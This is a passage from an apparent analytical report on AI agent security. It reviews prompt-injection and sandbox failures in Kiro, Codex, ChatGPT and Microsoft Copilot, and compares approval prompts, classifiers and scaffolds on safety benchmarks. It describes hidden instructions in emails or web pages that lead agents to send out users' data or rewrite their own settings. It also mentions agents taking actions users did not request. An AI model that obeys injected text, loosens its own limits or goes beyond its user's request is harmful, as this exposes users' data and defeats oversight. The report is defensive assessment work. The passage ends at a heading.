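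Other flaws in Kiro involved its settings. A prompt injection could run code through Kiro's settings files, so in August 2025 Amazon changed Kiro to ask for confirmation. According to AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, this fix applies only in Supervised mode, although the problem also affected Autopilot mode. In July 2026 the security companies Intezer (2026) and Kodem showed that hidden text on a web page could make Kiro rewrite a settings file and run an attacker's program without showing a suspicious prompt. According to Smith's *AWS Kiro Flaw Turned Hidden Web Text Into Code Execution*, Amazon fixed this too. Separately, AWS (2026) reported that Kiro's file-writing tool could reach files that the editor runs automatically, and fixed this in version 0.11.

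A coding agent with permission to change files may be able to change its own limits. The client therefore has to protect its settings from the model, whatever the user allows in the project. In September 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* described a flaw, since fixed by OpenAI, in how Codex handled configuration files. A year earlier, Rehberger had shown that coding agents on the same computer could change each other's settings. An agent that is safe on a clean test machine may therefore be less safe on a developer's laptop with other agents installed.

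Intezer argues that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, so the core problem in the July case was not that text on a web page could trick Kiro. That seems right about who is responsible, because although a more resistant model would make such attacks rarer, only Amazon could decide which files the model could change.

### Separate sandboxes with a shared service

On 8 September 2026 Check Point Research, part of a security company, disclosed a flaw in the environments where ChatGPT runs code. Each account had its own container, with no direct access to the internet or to other accounts' containers. But all the containers got software packages from the same internal service, and one account's container could read data that another's had left there.

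The attack required the victim's ChatGPT to receive a malicious prompt, for example in a shared conversation. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that in Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT then read email from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session while answering an ordinary question. Without a connected account, the leak would have exposed only the conversation. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session* that OpenAI confirmed it had shut down the shared service.

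ChatGPT's code environments had already failed in other ways. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a route from a supposedly isolated environment to the public internet. OpenAI closed this route on 20 February 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* explains that before May 2024, all the custom assistants that one person used shared a container and could read each other's files. A vendor that describes its sandbox as isolated should specify whether it means isolated from the internet, other customers or the same customer's other assistants.

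Outsiders can't easily discover a shared internal service. They can test for leaks between two accounts, but only through the routes they think to try, so they also need the vendor's description of its system. Willison (2026) has often complained that thin documentation makes it hard to know how far to trust a sandbox, and he praised Anthropic's account for its detail. The account is also useful partly because it includes failures.

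Testing Claude, Gemini or a GPT model alone wouldn't reveal Antigravity's default site list, Cowork's trusted domain or ChatGPT's package service. It would still be useful, because all three leaks began with a prompt injection and a more resistant model would have leaked less often. These cases don't show how common such flaws are, since researchers publish the weaknesses they find and rarely report failed attacks on a sandbox.

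### Measuring approval prompts

An approval prompt helps only if the client shows it and a person answers it. Neither Rovo nor Claude Cowork requested approval before the leaks described above. Before AWS (2026) fixed the problem in version 1.28.0, Kiro's command-line version could accept text piped in from elsewhere as the user's answer. AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) describes how Strands Agents Tools, a package for building agents, requested approval before running commands but let the model control a setting that could turn the prompt off.

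Even when the prompt works, people may not read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. However, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them, so they are willing to refuse something they have read. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

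Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers measured users' attention directly. A research vendor recruited the testers and recorded their decisions. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. The dangerous command existed only as text in one prompt, so nothing harmful ran if a tester approved it.

People refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, but their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate didn't fall as sessions became longer.

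Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. Human review was a poor backup in this experiment, though it might work better if people saw far fewer prompts.

With this many testers, chance can't explain the difference. How well the result applies to ordinary work is less certain. None of the testers' own files were at stake, so they may have read less carefully than people with something to lose. But the command was also clearly dangerous and may have had nothing to do with the task, whereas a real attacker would try to make it look routine.

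Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The outside vendor makes the count more credible, but Anthropic chose the comparison. The comparison also left out harmless commands. According to Anthropic's figures from May, auto mode blocked about 0.4% of these and missed about 17% of the actions in which Claude went further than the user wanted.

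Real sessions showed a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is less conclusive because users chose their own mode, and those who stayed with manual approval may have had riskier tasks.

Auto mode is also weaker against someone who targets it. In August 2026 Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 that he said succeeded 80% of the time in auto mode. In a few runs Claude noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude from doing so. The earlier result of no successes in 720 attempts came from a fixed set of attacks developed against an older model, so the two findings are compatible. Rehberger and Willison recommend that anyone who might attract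 an attacker use a sandbox with a restricted network and no passwords or keys inside.

The classifier also doesn't check every action. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test in which 36.8% of the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project. Auto mode allows these edits, many of them harmless, without a check.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and noted that the published data covers only Claude Code. An app for office work has different users and risky actions, such as sharing a folder or emailing a client, so the 13.6% and 89% figures can't replace testing in that app.

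A company can repeat the experiment with its own staff if the test never runs the dangerous command. If 7 of 50 people refused, the true refusal rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 26%, which is imprecise but low enough to show that the prompt can't be the only protection against a severe action. The company should also include unusual but harmless commands, to find out whether people are reading the prompts or just refusing anything unfamiliar.

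Assessors can also check the other limits in the table below with harmless material, such as dummy files, a spare email account and a server they control. These tests are best run with approval prompts off, where the client allows it, because a careful tester can otherwise hide a weak boundary by rejecting risky actions.

| Power | Worst effect | Limit that should hold | Evidence that it does |
|---|---|---|---|
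| Read files | Passwords or private documents leak | The model can reach only the chosen folder | No tool, including commands, can read a dummy file outside it |
| Change files | Work disappears, or the agent loosens its own limits | No changes outside the folder or to any agent's settings | Attempts at both fail on a computer with the usual software installed |
| Run commands | An attacker's program runs with the user's access | Commands run in a sandbox without passwords or keys | A documented boundary and an outside test of the current version |
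| Contact outside sites | Private data reaches a stranger | The network is off, or open only to named functions and accounts | The network log, and a failed upload to the tester's own account on an allowed service |
| Use a connected account | A stranger reads the user's email, or the agent sends messages in the user's name | The narrowest access the task needs, which ends when someone switches it off | The account's activity log and the model's tool list after the switch |
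| Run code on the vendor's servers | One customer's data reaches another | Customers' sessions have no common place to leave and read data | The vendor's list of shared services and a test with two accounts |
| Act after approval | The user approves a harmful action | Only a person can answer the prompt, and a fixed limit blocks the most severe actions | The share of dangerous test commands that users refuse, early and late in a session |

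## Using vulnerability reports as evidence: Microsoft Copilot, 2025 to 2026

Most of the failures described so far became public because an outside researcher found them and wrote a report. A good report shows that a failure was possible in a named product at a given time. One working demonstration is enough to show this, particularly if the vendor confirms it by releasing a fix. A report doesn't show how often the failure happens, because researchers usually keep trying until something works. It also gives no reason to think that products without reports are safer.

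Microsoft's Copilot products are a useful case for judging how much vulnerability reports can prove. Between June 2025 and December 2026, security companies published detailed accounts of attacks on these products, and Microsoft issued public records for several of them. Each record has a CVE number that identifies the vulnerability and usually a CVSS score that rates its severity from 0 to 10.

### Why the number of reports is misleading

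The number of published reports on a product depends on more than its flaws:

published reports = flaws × share that someone finds × share of those finds that become public

Suppose a popular assistant has 10 flaws, and researchers find 60% of them and publish 80% of what they find, which gives about five reports. Suppose a less popular assistant has 30 flaws, but researchers find only 10% of them and publish half of what they find, which gives one or two reports. A buyer who chose the assistant with fewer reports would get the one with three times as many flaws.

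Copilot attracts researchers because it is well known and can read companies' files and email. Microsoft's record for CoSnitch, the Copilot flaws that involved planted memories, lists three separately credited finders, including a Microsoft employee. A small company's support bot, by contrast, may never have been checked for flaws.

Searching for flaws has also become easier. Cato AI Labs, part of the security company Cato Networks, used AI agents to find its latest Copilot flaws, according to *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026). The agents wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next tests. More reports in 2027 could therefore mean only that more agents are looking. Reports on ordinary software have also become very common. *The November 2026 Security Update Review* (Childs, 2026) counted about 1,090 new Microsoft CVEs in the November release and about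 1,400 in October's.

Many finders sell security products. Aim Security, the startup that found the EchoLeak flaw, shared it exclusively with Fortune before publication (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Cato bought Aim three months later, and the same team later found the 2026 flaws. Cato's own account, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), appears on a site that sells AI red teaming and security for AI agents. The flaws were real, since Microsoft fixed them, but the finders' commercial interest probably influences which products they examine and how alarming their descriptions are. Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made" therefore deserves more caution than its dates and demonstrations.

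The named attacks are also only part of the record. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59286* (2025) lists a flaw in Copilot's chat with a severity score of 9.3, and Microsoft published another flaw, in the business chat, in May 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-54130* (2026) reports one from the following month with a score of 9.8, higher than any public score among the named attacks. The cause was missing authentication, an ordinary software fault that a test of the model would be unlikely to find.

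Reports seldom identify the model version. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* mentions only "OpenAI's GPT models" in its account of EchoLeak. The database entry for the same flaw (GCVE, 2025) has a dash in place of the affected product version. The omission is understandable because Microsoft updates the service on its own servers, but it makes it hard to tell later what changed between two reports.

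### The named Copilot flaws

The table gives the public dates. Where a source gives only a month, or one period for several reports, the second-to-last column shows the shortest and longest possible repair times.

| Flaw | Edition and feature | User action | Reported | Fixed | Disclosed | Days from report to fix | Microsoft's CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot, images in answers | Normal use | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | 90–150 | 9.3 |
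| Reprompt | Consumer Copilot, links that fill in a prompt | One click | August 2025 | January 2026 | By 30 March 2026 | 123–183 | Not given |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot enterprise search, links that fill in a search | One click | Not given | By 4 June 2026 | 15 June 2026 | Unknown | 6.5 |
| CoSnitch | Consumer Copilot, links and memory | One click, or asking for a summary | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | August 2026 | 230–260 | 8.8 |
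| ReLeak, code | Microsoft 365 Copilot, code interpreter | Normal use | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 28–50 | 8.6 |
| ReLeak, files | Microsoft 365 Copilot, files it creates | Normal use | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 83–105 | Not public |
| ReLeak, images | Microsoft 365 Copilot, images in answers | Normal use | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 87–109 | Not public |

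EchoLeak and ReLeak were zero-click attacks, meaning the victim didn't have to click or approve anything. An attacker sent an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot retrieved it when the victim asked an ordinary work question. Only people whose questions led Copilot to that email were exposed.

EchoLeak got past Copilot's classifier for detecting injected instructions, its filters that removed links and images, and its policy on which sites images could load from. Aim's researchers expected their technique to work on other assistants that retrieve documents, but they had applied it only to Copilot. Their prediction was plausible because Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* describes the attack as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products.

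The Reprompt attack started with a link to Microsoft's own site that filled in a prompt for the user. A single click could expose details such as the user's name and location and a summary of the last conversation, and the leak could continue after the user closed the chat. In *Reprompt*, Varonis researcher Taler (2026) explains that Copilot's safeguard against leaks didn't cover every request, and suspects Microsoft had limited it to keep Copilot fast.

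*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that used a similar link in the enterprise edition, where Copilot can search a whole organisation's documents. The attack required three weaknesses together: the search box accepted instructions from a link, the browser could display part of an answer before Copilot had made it safe, and the image policy allowed Bing, which can itself load outside pages. The last two don't depend on the model. The stolen data could include one-time security codes from the victim's inbox.

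ReLeak's three routes started with the same kind of email but used different Copilot features to send the data out. One used images in an answer. Another used Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF files that Copilot created with contents that caused Microsoft's background software to contact an outside server. Antipov reports that in tests this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. An assessor who uses a harmless link to test a client should therefore also test files that the assistant creates, and keep the server log running for a while after the conversation ends.

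Microsoft guaranteed in its documentation that the code interpreter had no incoming or outgoing network traffic, but Cato's researchers used ReLeak's code route to get data out of it directly. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those agents.

### What the repair times show

Microsoft repaired the code interpreter within about seven weeks, while the other two ReLeak routes took roughly three months. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) matches each date to its flaw. A broken sandbox may be easier to repair than a feature that involves Bing or the processing of everyone's files, but Microsoft hasn't explained the difference.

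The table has too few cases to show whether Microsoft is getting faster at fixing vulnerabilities. CoSnitch took more than seven months to fix, the longest in the table, and Microsoft fixed it only a month before it quickly repaired the code interpreter. The table may also overrepresent quick fixes, because researchers often wait for a fix before they publish, so slow fixes that are still under way are missing.

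Users were at risk from the time each weakness first appeared in the product, so the repair time covers only part of that period. None of these reports gives the starting date. The public also finds out late. Someone who looked up the named attacks on 1 November 2026 would have found EchoLeak, Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, all fixed. Two of the three ReLeak routes were still open that day, and neither had a full public record even when Cato published its findings a month later. A record that shows only fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence that a product is currently safe, even if researchers study it closely.

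### What the severity scores show

Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own severity scale but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, which counts as medium. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* reports that the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, because its assessors thought the attack needed no action by the user. That judgement accounts for the whole difference between the two scores under the CVSS formula. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that both Microsoft and the database gave 6.5. The database may have changed its entry between the two articles.

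According to GCVE, EchoLeak also has two scores, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US database. Microsoft's assessors thought the attack reached beyond the vulnerable component and could alter data, but the database's assessors disagreed on both points. If Expert Insights is right about SearchLeak, the US database scored the two flaws the same, while Microsoft scored them 2.8 points apart.

CoSnitch is recorded as an information disclosure vulnerability, but Microsoft also scored it as a serious threat to data integrity and service availability. An assessor comparing two flaws should read these individual ratings, because the overall score doesn't show them.

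None of the CVSS scores includes the chance that the model obeys a hidden instruction. The formula does include attack complexity, which Microsoft rated low for EchoLeak, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, but an attack that works in 5% of attempts could easily get the same score as one that works in 95%. In terms of the earlier expression for the probability of harm, CVSS mainly describes how bad the effect is once an attack has succeeded.

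### Whether the series shows that the client matters

EchoLeak and SearchLeak became public a year apart, not within six months as The Next Web reports. The Next Web also says that EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak each got past the protections from the previous fix, but Reprompt affected the consumer edition of Copilot, so it couldn't have got past a fix in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The evidence better supports a more limited conclusion, that a flaw can affect one edition of a product and not another. Taler states that Reprompt didn't affect enterprise customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, although that product has the same vendor as the affected one and a similar name. This fits with the idea that the software around a model makes a large difference to its safety.

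But the statement that "enterprise customers are not affected" covered only the complete Reprompt attack. Taler was surprised to find that the same entry point, a link that fills in text for Copilot, also worked in enterprise search, where Microsoft was supposed to have stronger protections. Anyone who read the statement as a general assurance would have been wrong by June 2026 at the latest. When a vendor uses this phrase, it helps to ask whether the other edition lacks the feature, blocks the attack at a later point, or wasn't tested.

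The series also shows that closing one route can leave others open. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by 4 June 2026, though it hasn't published exactly what it changed. Within eleven weeks, Cato had reported a new attack that also sent data out through Bing but, unlike SearchLeak, didn't need a click.

EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak's image route all relied on a Microsoft service that Copilot's image policy trusted and that could contact outside servers. This weakness would have existed whichever model Copilot used.

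ReLeak comes closest to separating the client from the model. The attacks began the same way, in the same product and the same summer, but each used a different feature to send data out. Between 17 September and 11 November, Microsoft had closed the code route but not the other two, so the danger of the same hidden email depended on which features Copilot could use. This still isn't a controlled comparison, because Microsoft may also have adjusted its filters or changed models during those weeks, and nobody has published repeated tests of all three routes on the same days.

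Over the full 18 months, much more could have changed. Copilot now uses Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's, and newer models resist injections better. Copilot also gained features such as file creation and code execution, and researchers got better tools. If the model improved while the client became more exposed, the two changes could largely cancel out, leaving the list of reports much as if neither had changed.

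Several kinds of evidence discussed earlier separate the client's effects from the model's better than vulnerability reports do. The table ranks them from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | Example | What it can show about the client |
|---|---|---|
| One setting changes while the model and client stay the same | OpenClaw in Telegram with previews on and off | The setting caused the difference |
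| Tests of several apps for one service in the same period | ChatGPT's check on image addresses on the web and on phones | The apps differ, though instructions or model versions might too |
| A vendor's record with a separate fix for each app | CVE-2026-26133 in Copilot | The apps needed a change, but the model's part is unknown |
| A finder's statement that one edition is unaffected | Reprompt | The editions differ in some way, possibly in the model |
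| A series of reports over time | EchoLeak to ReLeak | Similar failures recur, for reasons that may vary |
| The number of reports, or their severity scores | Any count of Copilot CVEs | Very little |

CVE-2026-26133 deserves more attention than its generic title suggests, because GCVE (2026) lists separate version numbers for Microsoft 365 Copilot on Android and on iOS, and for the Edge browser on phones. On Android, for example, versions before 16.0.19815.10000 were affected. An assessor can compare that number with the version on employees' phones, which is impossible when a flaw's record has only a dash in place of a version number.

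This ranking covers only how well each report identifies the client application as the cause. A report near the bottom can still settle other questions. If a company's policy forbids any known way for a stranger's email to send out customer data, ReLeak alone was enough to show that Microsoft 365 Copilot broke that policy in the summer of 2026.

### Microsoft's account

Microsoft fixed the named flaws on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft's record for SearchLeak, describes the flaw as "already fully mitigated" and gives transparency as the purpose of the CVE. Server-side fixes gave Copilot customers an advantage over users of the ChatGPT apps, some of whom waited months for a check that others already had.

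A fix on the vendor's servers is also harder to verify. A company can't install the old and new versions side by side, and it may not notice if a later server change brings the weakness back. The most it can do is ask the vendor whether the researchers' original test now runs automatically before each release, and run a harmless version of that test itself.

Microsoft also reports no known exploitation. Its SearchLeak record has "No" under exploitation, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the company said the same about EchoLeak. Cato knew of no affected customers when it published ReLeak. Microsoft's statements are stronger evidence than Cato's because only Microsoft can search its own services' logs. Customers would also have had difficulty noticing the attacks, since the link or request that a site-reputation filter checked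 would have been to a Microsoft domain.

Microsoft doesn't explain in the records how it looked for exploitation or how far back its logs go. The records can also go out of date. Microsoft last revised its SearchLeak record on 4 June, eleven days before Varonis published the attack, so the "No" can't cover exploitation by anyone who learned of the attack from the publication. That probably doesn't matter here, because the fix was already in place.

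Automatic risk estimates are even worse for services like Copilot. GCVE's page on EchoLeak includes an estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit the flaw within the next 30 days. In November 2026 it was about 7%, higher than for roughly 94% of vulnerabilities, although Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak on its servers 18 months earlier. A security team that prioritized by this number would spend time on a flaw that no longer affected it and that only Microsoft could repair.

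Microsoft's broader response is layered defence, in which filters, instructions to the model, and limits on outgoing data each stop some attacks. SearchLeak supports this approach. Taler writes that the attack needed all three weaknesses, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it. The layers may also have stopped many attempts that researchers never published.

But several layers can add less protection than their individual miss rates suggest. If four layers each missed 10% of attacks and failed independently, only 1 attack in 10,000 would get through. That calculation doesn't hold when attackers design an attack to pass every layer, as the researchers who found EchoLeak did with a single email. The image policy also failed repeatedly because it trusted Microsoft's own services. A layer that blocks all outside requests from a feature would add much more than another filter for suspicious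 wording.

Such a block would make the files that Copilot creates plainer, since they couldn't contain outside images. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a company that handles medical or legal records, but Microsoft sells the same product to many other customers who would probably object.

### How vendors classify prompt-injection reports

Vendors also affect the public record when they decide whether a report describes a product vulnerability, a problem with the model or neither. Microsoft's test is whether the injection has a security impact. Similar findings can be treated differently, as the other companies' handling of the reports described earlier shows.

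| Company | Report | Company's decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Data leaks through Copilot, 2025 and 2026 | Product vulnerabilities | Fixes, and CVE records for most of the named flaws |
| Google | Data leaks through Antigravity, November 2025 | Known issues | No bounty for further reports |
| OpenAI | False memories planted in ChatGPT, May 2024 | A model safety issue | Closed, though OpenAI later fixed a leak that used them |
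| OpenAI | Data leak through the log viewer, November 2025 | Not applicable, and later a vulnerability | Reopened after publication |
| Anthropic | Data leak through Claude's fetch tool, July 2026 | A problem it had already found | Fixed, without a bounty |

These are decisions in individual cases, and the companies may have changed their rules since, so an assessor should read the current rules before relying on these decisions. Bugcrowd, not OpenAI, made the first decision on the log viewer, so that case may show a failure of communication more than a policy. In Anthropic's case, refusing a bounty had no bearing on whether the problem was real.

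The categories in the CVE records fit Microsoft's approach. Microsoft filed SearchLeak and CoSnitch under command injection, an old category for software that lets someone else's data act as a command. It filed EchoLeak under a broader category, for output that becomes dangerous when another component uses it. Under both categories, the fault lies at least partly in the system around the model, so the product team is responsible for a fix.

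OpenAI's label for the false memories had the opposite effect. If a company treats a planted instruction purely as a model problem, the report may go to people who can retrain the model but can't change what an app loads. The label is sometimes right. If a model gives dangerous advice after reading a hostile page, and the client only displays text, the obvious remedy is better training or a filter. It helps to ask whether a change to the client could have prevented the harm even with the same model output. Such a change could have prevented it in every named Copilot flaw where Copilot sent data to an outside server.

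Google's approach is harder to judge. Listing a known weakness is honest and informs users who read the list, and paying for every new demonstration of the same problem would waste money. But without a bounty, researchers have less reason to find out how serious the problem is in practice, and a listed flaw may never get a CVE number or a fix date.

These choices make comparisons between companies unreliable. If Microsoft issues a record for a leak it has already fixed and another company closes a similar report as a model issue, Microsoft will appear to have the worse product. An assessor can compare vendors more fairly by asking each one for the prompt-injection reports it rejected or classed as model problems over the past year, with its reasons and any changes that followed. Vendors that are reluctant to share details of unfixed flaws can still name the affected feature, the effect and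 their decision without explaining how the attack works.

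## Measuring one model in several clients

Too much changed between the Copilot reports to separate the client's part in the failures from the model's. An experiment can separate them by running the same version of a model in two or more clients on the same tasks and comparing what happens. Researchers published several such experiments in 2026, and their results differ a lot on how much the client matters.

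### Setting up the comparison

Keeping the model the same takes some care, because a provider may answer with a different version from the one the tester wanted. For *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) had to discard 2,000 answers because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Testers should therefore save the version name that comes with each response, along with the reasoning setting.

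Changing only the client is hard because each client has its own system prompt, tools and limit on how many turns the model can take. *EVOMAL* (2026) tested one attack in several coding agents with the same tasks, retrieved material and sandbox. It made an exception for one model, which needed a limit of 50 turns to finish its work in Claude Code. With a lower limit, unfinished tasks could have looked like resisted attacks.

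If each client keeps its default settings, the comparison shows a buyer which product does better with that model, but not why. To find the cause, the tester has to change one setting at a time, as in the earlier test of link previews in OpenClaw. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw and in the model developers' own tools, Claude Code and Codex. That design can show whether a model behaves better in software its developer built for it.

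The tester also needs to record both what the model produced in each run and what happened as a result. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that installs a software package which secretly sends out passwords. The agent's log shows an ordinary installation, and the leak appears only in the receiving server's records. The benchmark therefore uses programs that check files, databases and server logs. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) likewise scores the lasting changes an agent makes, not what it writes.

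But checking only the end state, such as which software was installed, can also miss a difference between clients. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) had coding agents set up projects that specified software versions with known security flaws. Claude Opus 4.8 installed the flawed version in all 30 runs in Claude Code and all 30 in Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding tool. It then warned the user in 28 of the Claude Code runs but only 15 of the Copilot CLI runs.

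An agent may also avoid harm only because it can't do the task. Feng and colleagues pair each of their 212 risky tasks with a harmless version, and they count a risky task's result only if the agent can complete the harmless version. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 completed 92.0% of the harmless tasks and caused harm in 20.9% of the risky tasks that counted.

The two records and the harmless task together help to locate the cause of a difference between two clients.

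| Model's output | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same harmful request in both clients | Harm in one | One client blocked the request |
| A harmful request in one client only | Harm in that client | The client's instructions, tools or input changed the model's behaviour |
| No harmful request in either | Harm in one | The client acted without the model, as when Claude Code ran a project's code too early |
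| No harmful request in either | No harm, but one client also fails the harmless task | That client's result says little about safety |

### Six models in three scaffolds

Gringras tested whether safety scores measured on a bare model still hold when a scaffold calls it. He registered his hypotheses and most of his analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering method afterwards. He tested the February 2026 versions of six models: Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model answered questions from four benchmarks, first directly and then through three scaffolds.

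In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the second, another copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy can revise it once. In the third, map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call, and combines the results in a final call.

After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. Averaged over the benchmarks, 75.9% of answers were safe in direct use, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. A small measured difference doesn't prove that the true difference is small, because an estimate from few cases may be imprecise. Gringras had therefore set a margin of 2 percentage points in advance and required the whole 90% confidence interval to fit inside it. The interval ran from −1.2 to −0.3 points for ReAct and from −1.4 to −0.3 for the critic, so both passed.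 These scaffolds probably lower the average score, but by too little to matter.

Map-reduce lowered it to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). That is about one extra failure in every 14 cases, but the figure applies only to this mix of benchmarks, and results varied widely between them.

| Benchmark | What counts as safe | Safe in direct use | Change with map-reduce |
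|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | The true answer instead of a common misconception | 83.5% | −19.3 points |
| BBQ | The correct answer instead of a social stereotype | 90.8% | About −8 points |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | Answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones | 74.5% | +8.4 points |
| Sycophancy | Not giving the answer that suits the user's views | 33.8% | +0.4 points |

The improvement on the third benchmark had a drawback. With map-reduce, GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37.1% of harmless requests instead of 57.1%, but Llama 4 refused only 83.2% of harmful ones instead of 94.4%.

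### What map-reduce removed

Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and much of the loss seems to come from the model usually leaving out the answer options when it split a question up. Gringras traced 150 questions through the scaffold. Half of them arrived with visible options, but only 8 of the 423 sub-questions contained any. The final call included the options again, but the model had to choose between them using answers written in other calls without the options.

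To test this explanation, he added the options to every sub-question and reran 200 TruthfulQA and BBQ questions on five models. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers in direct use, 157 with map-reduce and 186 with map-reduce after the options were restored, so restoring them recovered about 91% of the loss. It recovered 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. The missing options probably explain most of the loss for three of the five models. However, the change also told the model to consider the options, and that instruction may have helped by itself.

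A missing list of options isn't necessarily harmful. In a separate experiment, models answered some of the same questions in their own words, without a scaffold that split up the questions, and the share of safe answers rose from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because another model judged the free answers while a program matched the multiple-choice ones. Either way, a drop of 7.3 points on these benchmarks doesn't mean the models became 7.3 points less safe for people who type ordinary requests.

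The underlying problem could still affect real products. If a scaffold can drop the answer options from a question, it can also drop a sentence saying that a document is confidential. Gringras recommends that auditors check what share of the safety-critical instructions reaches the last calls in the chain. Someone with access to the scaffold's logs can check this without a benchmark.

Scaffolds with the same name can have very different effects. Gringras tested the map-reduce chain from LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, with each sub-call receiving the original question. DeepSeek's score on 50 BBQ questions fell by 4 points with LangChain's chain and by 28 points with Gringras's own map-reduce scaffold. Four points is only two questions, so LangChain's chain may have caused no loss at all.

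### Why the averages mislead

On the sycophancy benchmark, the map-reduce scaffold had almost no effect on average, but it changed the scores of individual models a great deal. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion in 49.0% of cases in direct use, and this fell to 32.2% with map-reduce. Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Opus's lead over Llama therefore shrank from 38.0 points to 2.4.

One possible reason is that the sub-questions sometimes repeated the user's politics or values. Opus's sub-questions did this in about half of the cases and Llama's in about a quarter. Opus resisted the user's opinion in 18.7% of the cases where its sub-questions did this, compared with 46.0% of the others. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, and the cases may have differed in other ways, so this explanation still needs to be tested.

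The critic scaffold's average effect was within 2 points, but that average also hides a large drop in accuracy on some BBQ questions. When the accompanying passage contained the answer, the critic lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. When the right response was that nobody can tell, it raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6%. Gringras had told the critic to look for bias, among other things, which may have made the models too reluctant to give an answer that the passage contained. A company that adds such a critic to an assistant for reading documents could end up with a less useful product.

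These results count against the general claim that scaffolds make models less safe. Two of the three scaffolds had almost no average effect, and the third improved some models on some benchmarks. But the results also support testing each configuration, because someone who relied on the average for sycophancy would have missed the large fall for Opus. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The 0.5% figure can understate how much scaffolds affect individual models, because opposite effects on different models cancel out.

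The scoring method can also create a difference between clients. Agents often write long answers that include some reasoning, and a program that looks for typical refusal phrases can misclassify them. When Gringras compared such a program with a model acting as judge, four of his five exploratory findings disappeared, reversed or shrank. On one measure of how DeepSeek handled borderline requests, the program's scores fell by 14.2 points, while the judge's rose by 3.6. Anyone who compares clients should read a sample of the answers from each before trusting the totals.

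Gringras built most of his test software with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. Without Opus, the average loss from map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, so the main finding doesn't depend on Opus. A more important limit is that the models only answered questions and couldn't do damage, so the comparison provides little evidence about agents that send email or change files. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's objection to questionnaires applies here too.

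### The same model in agents that can act

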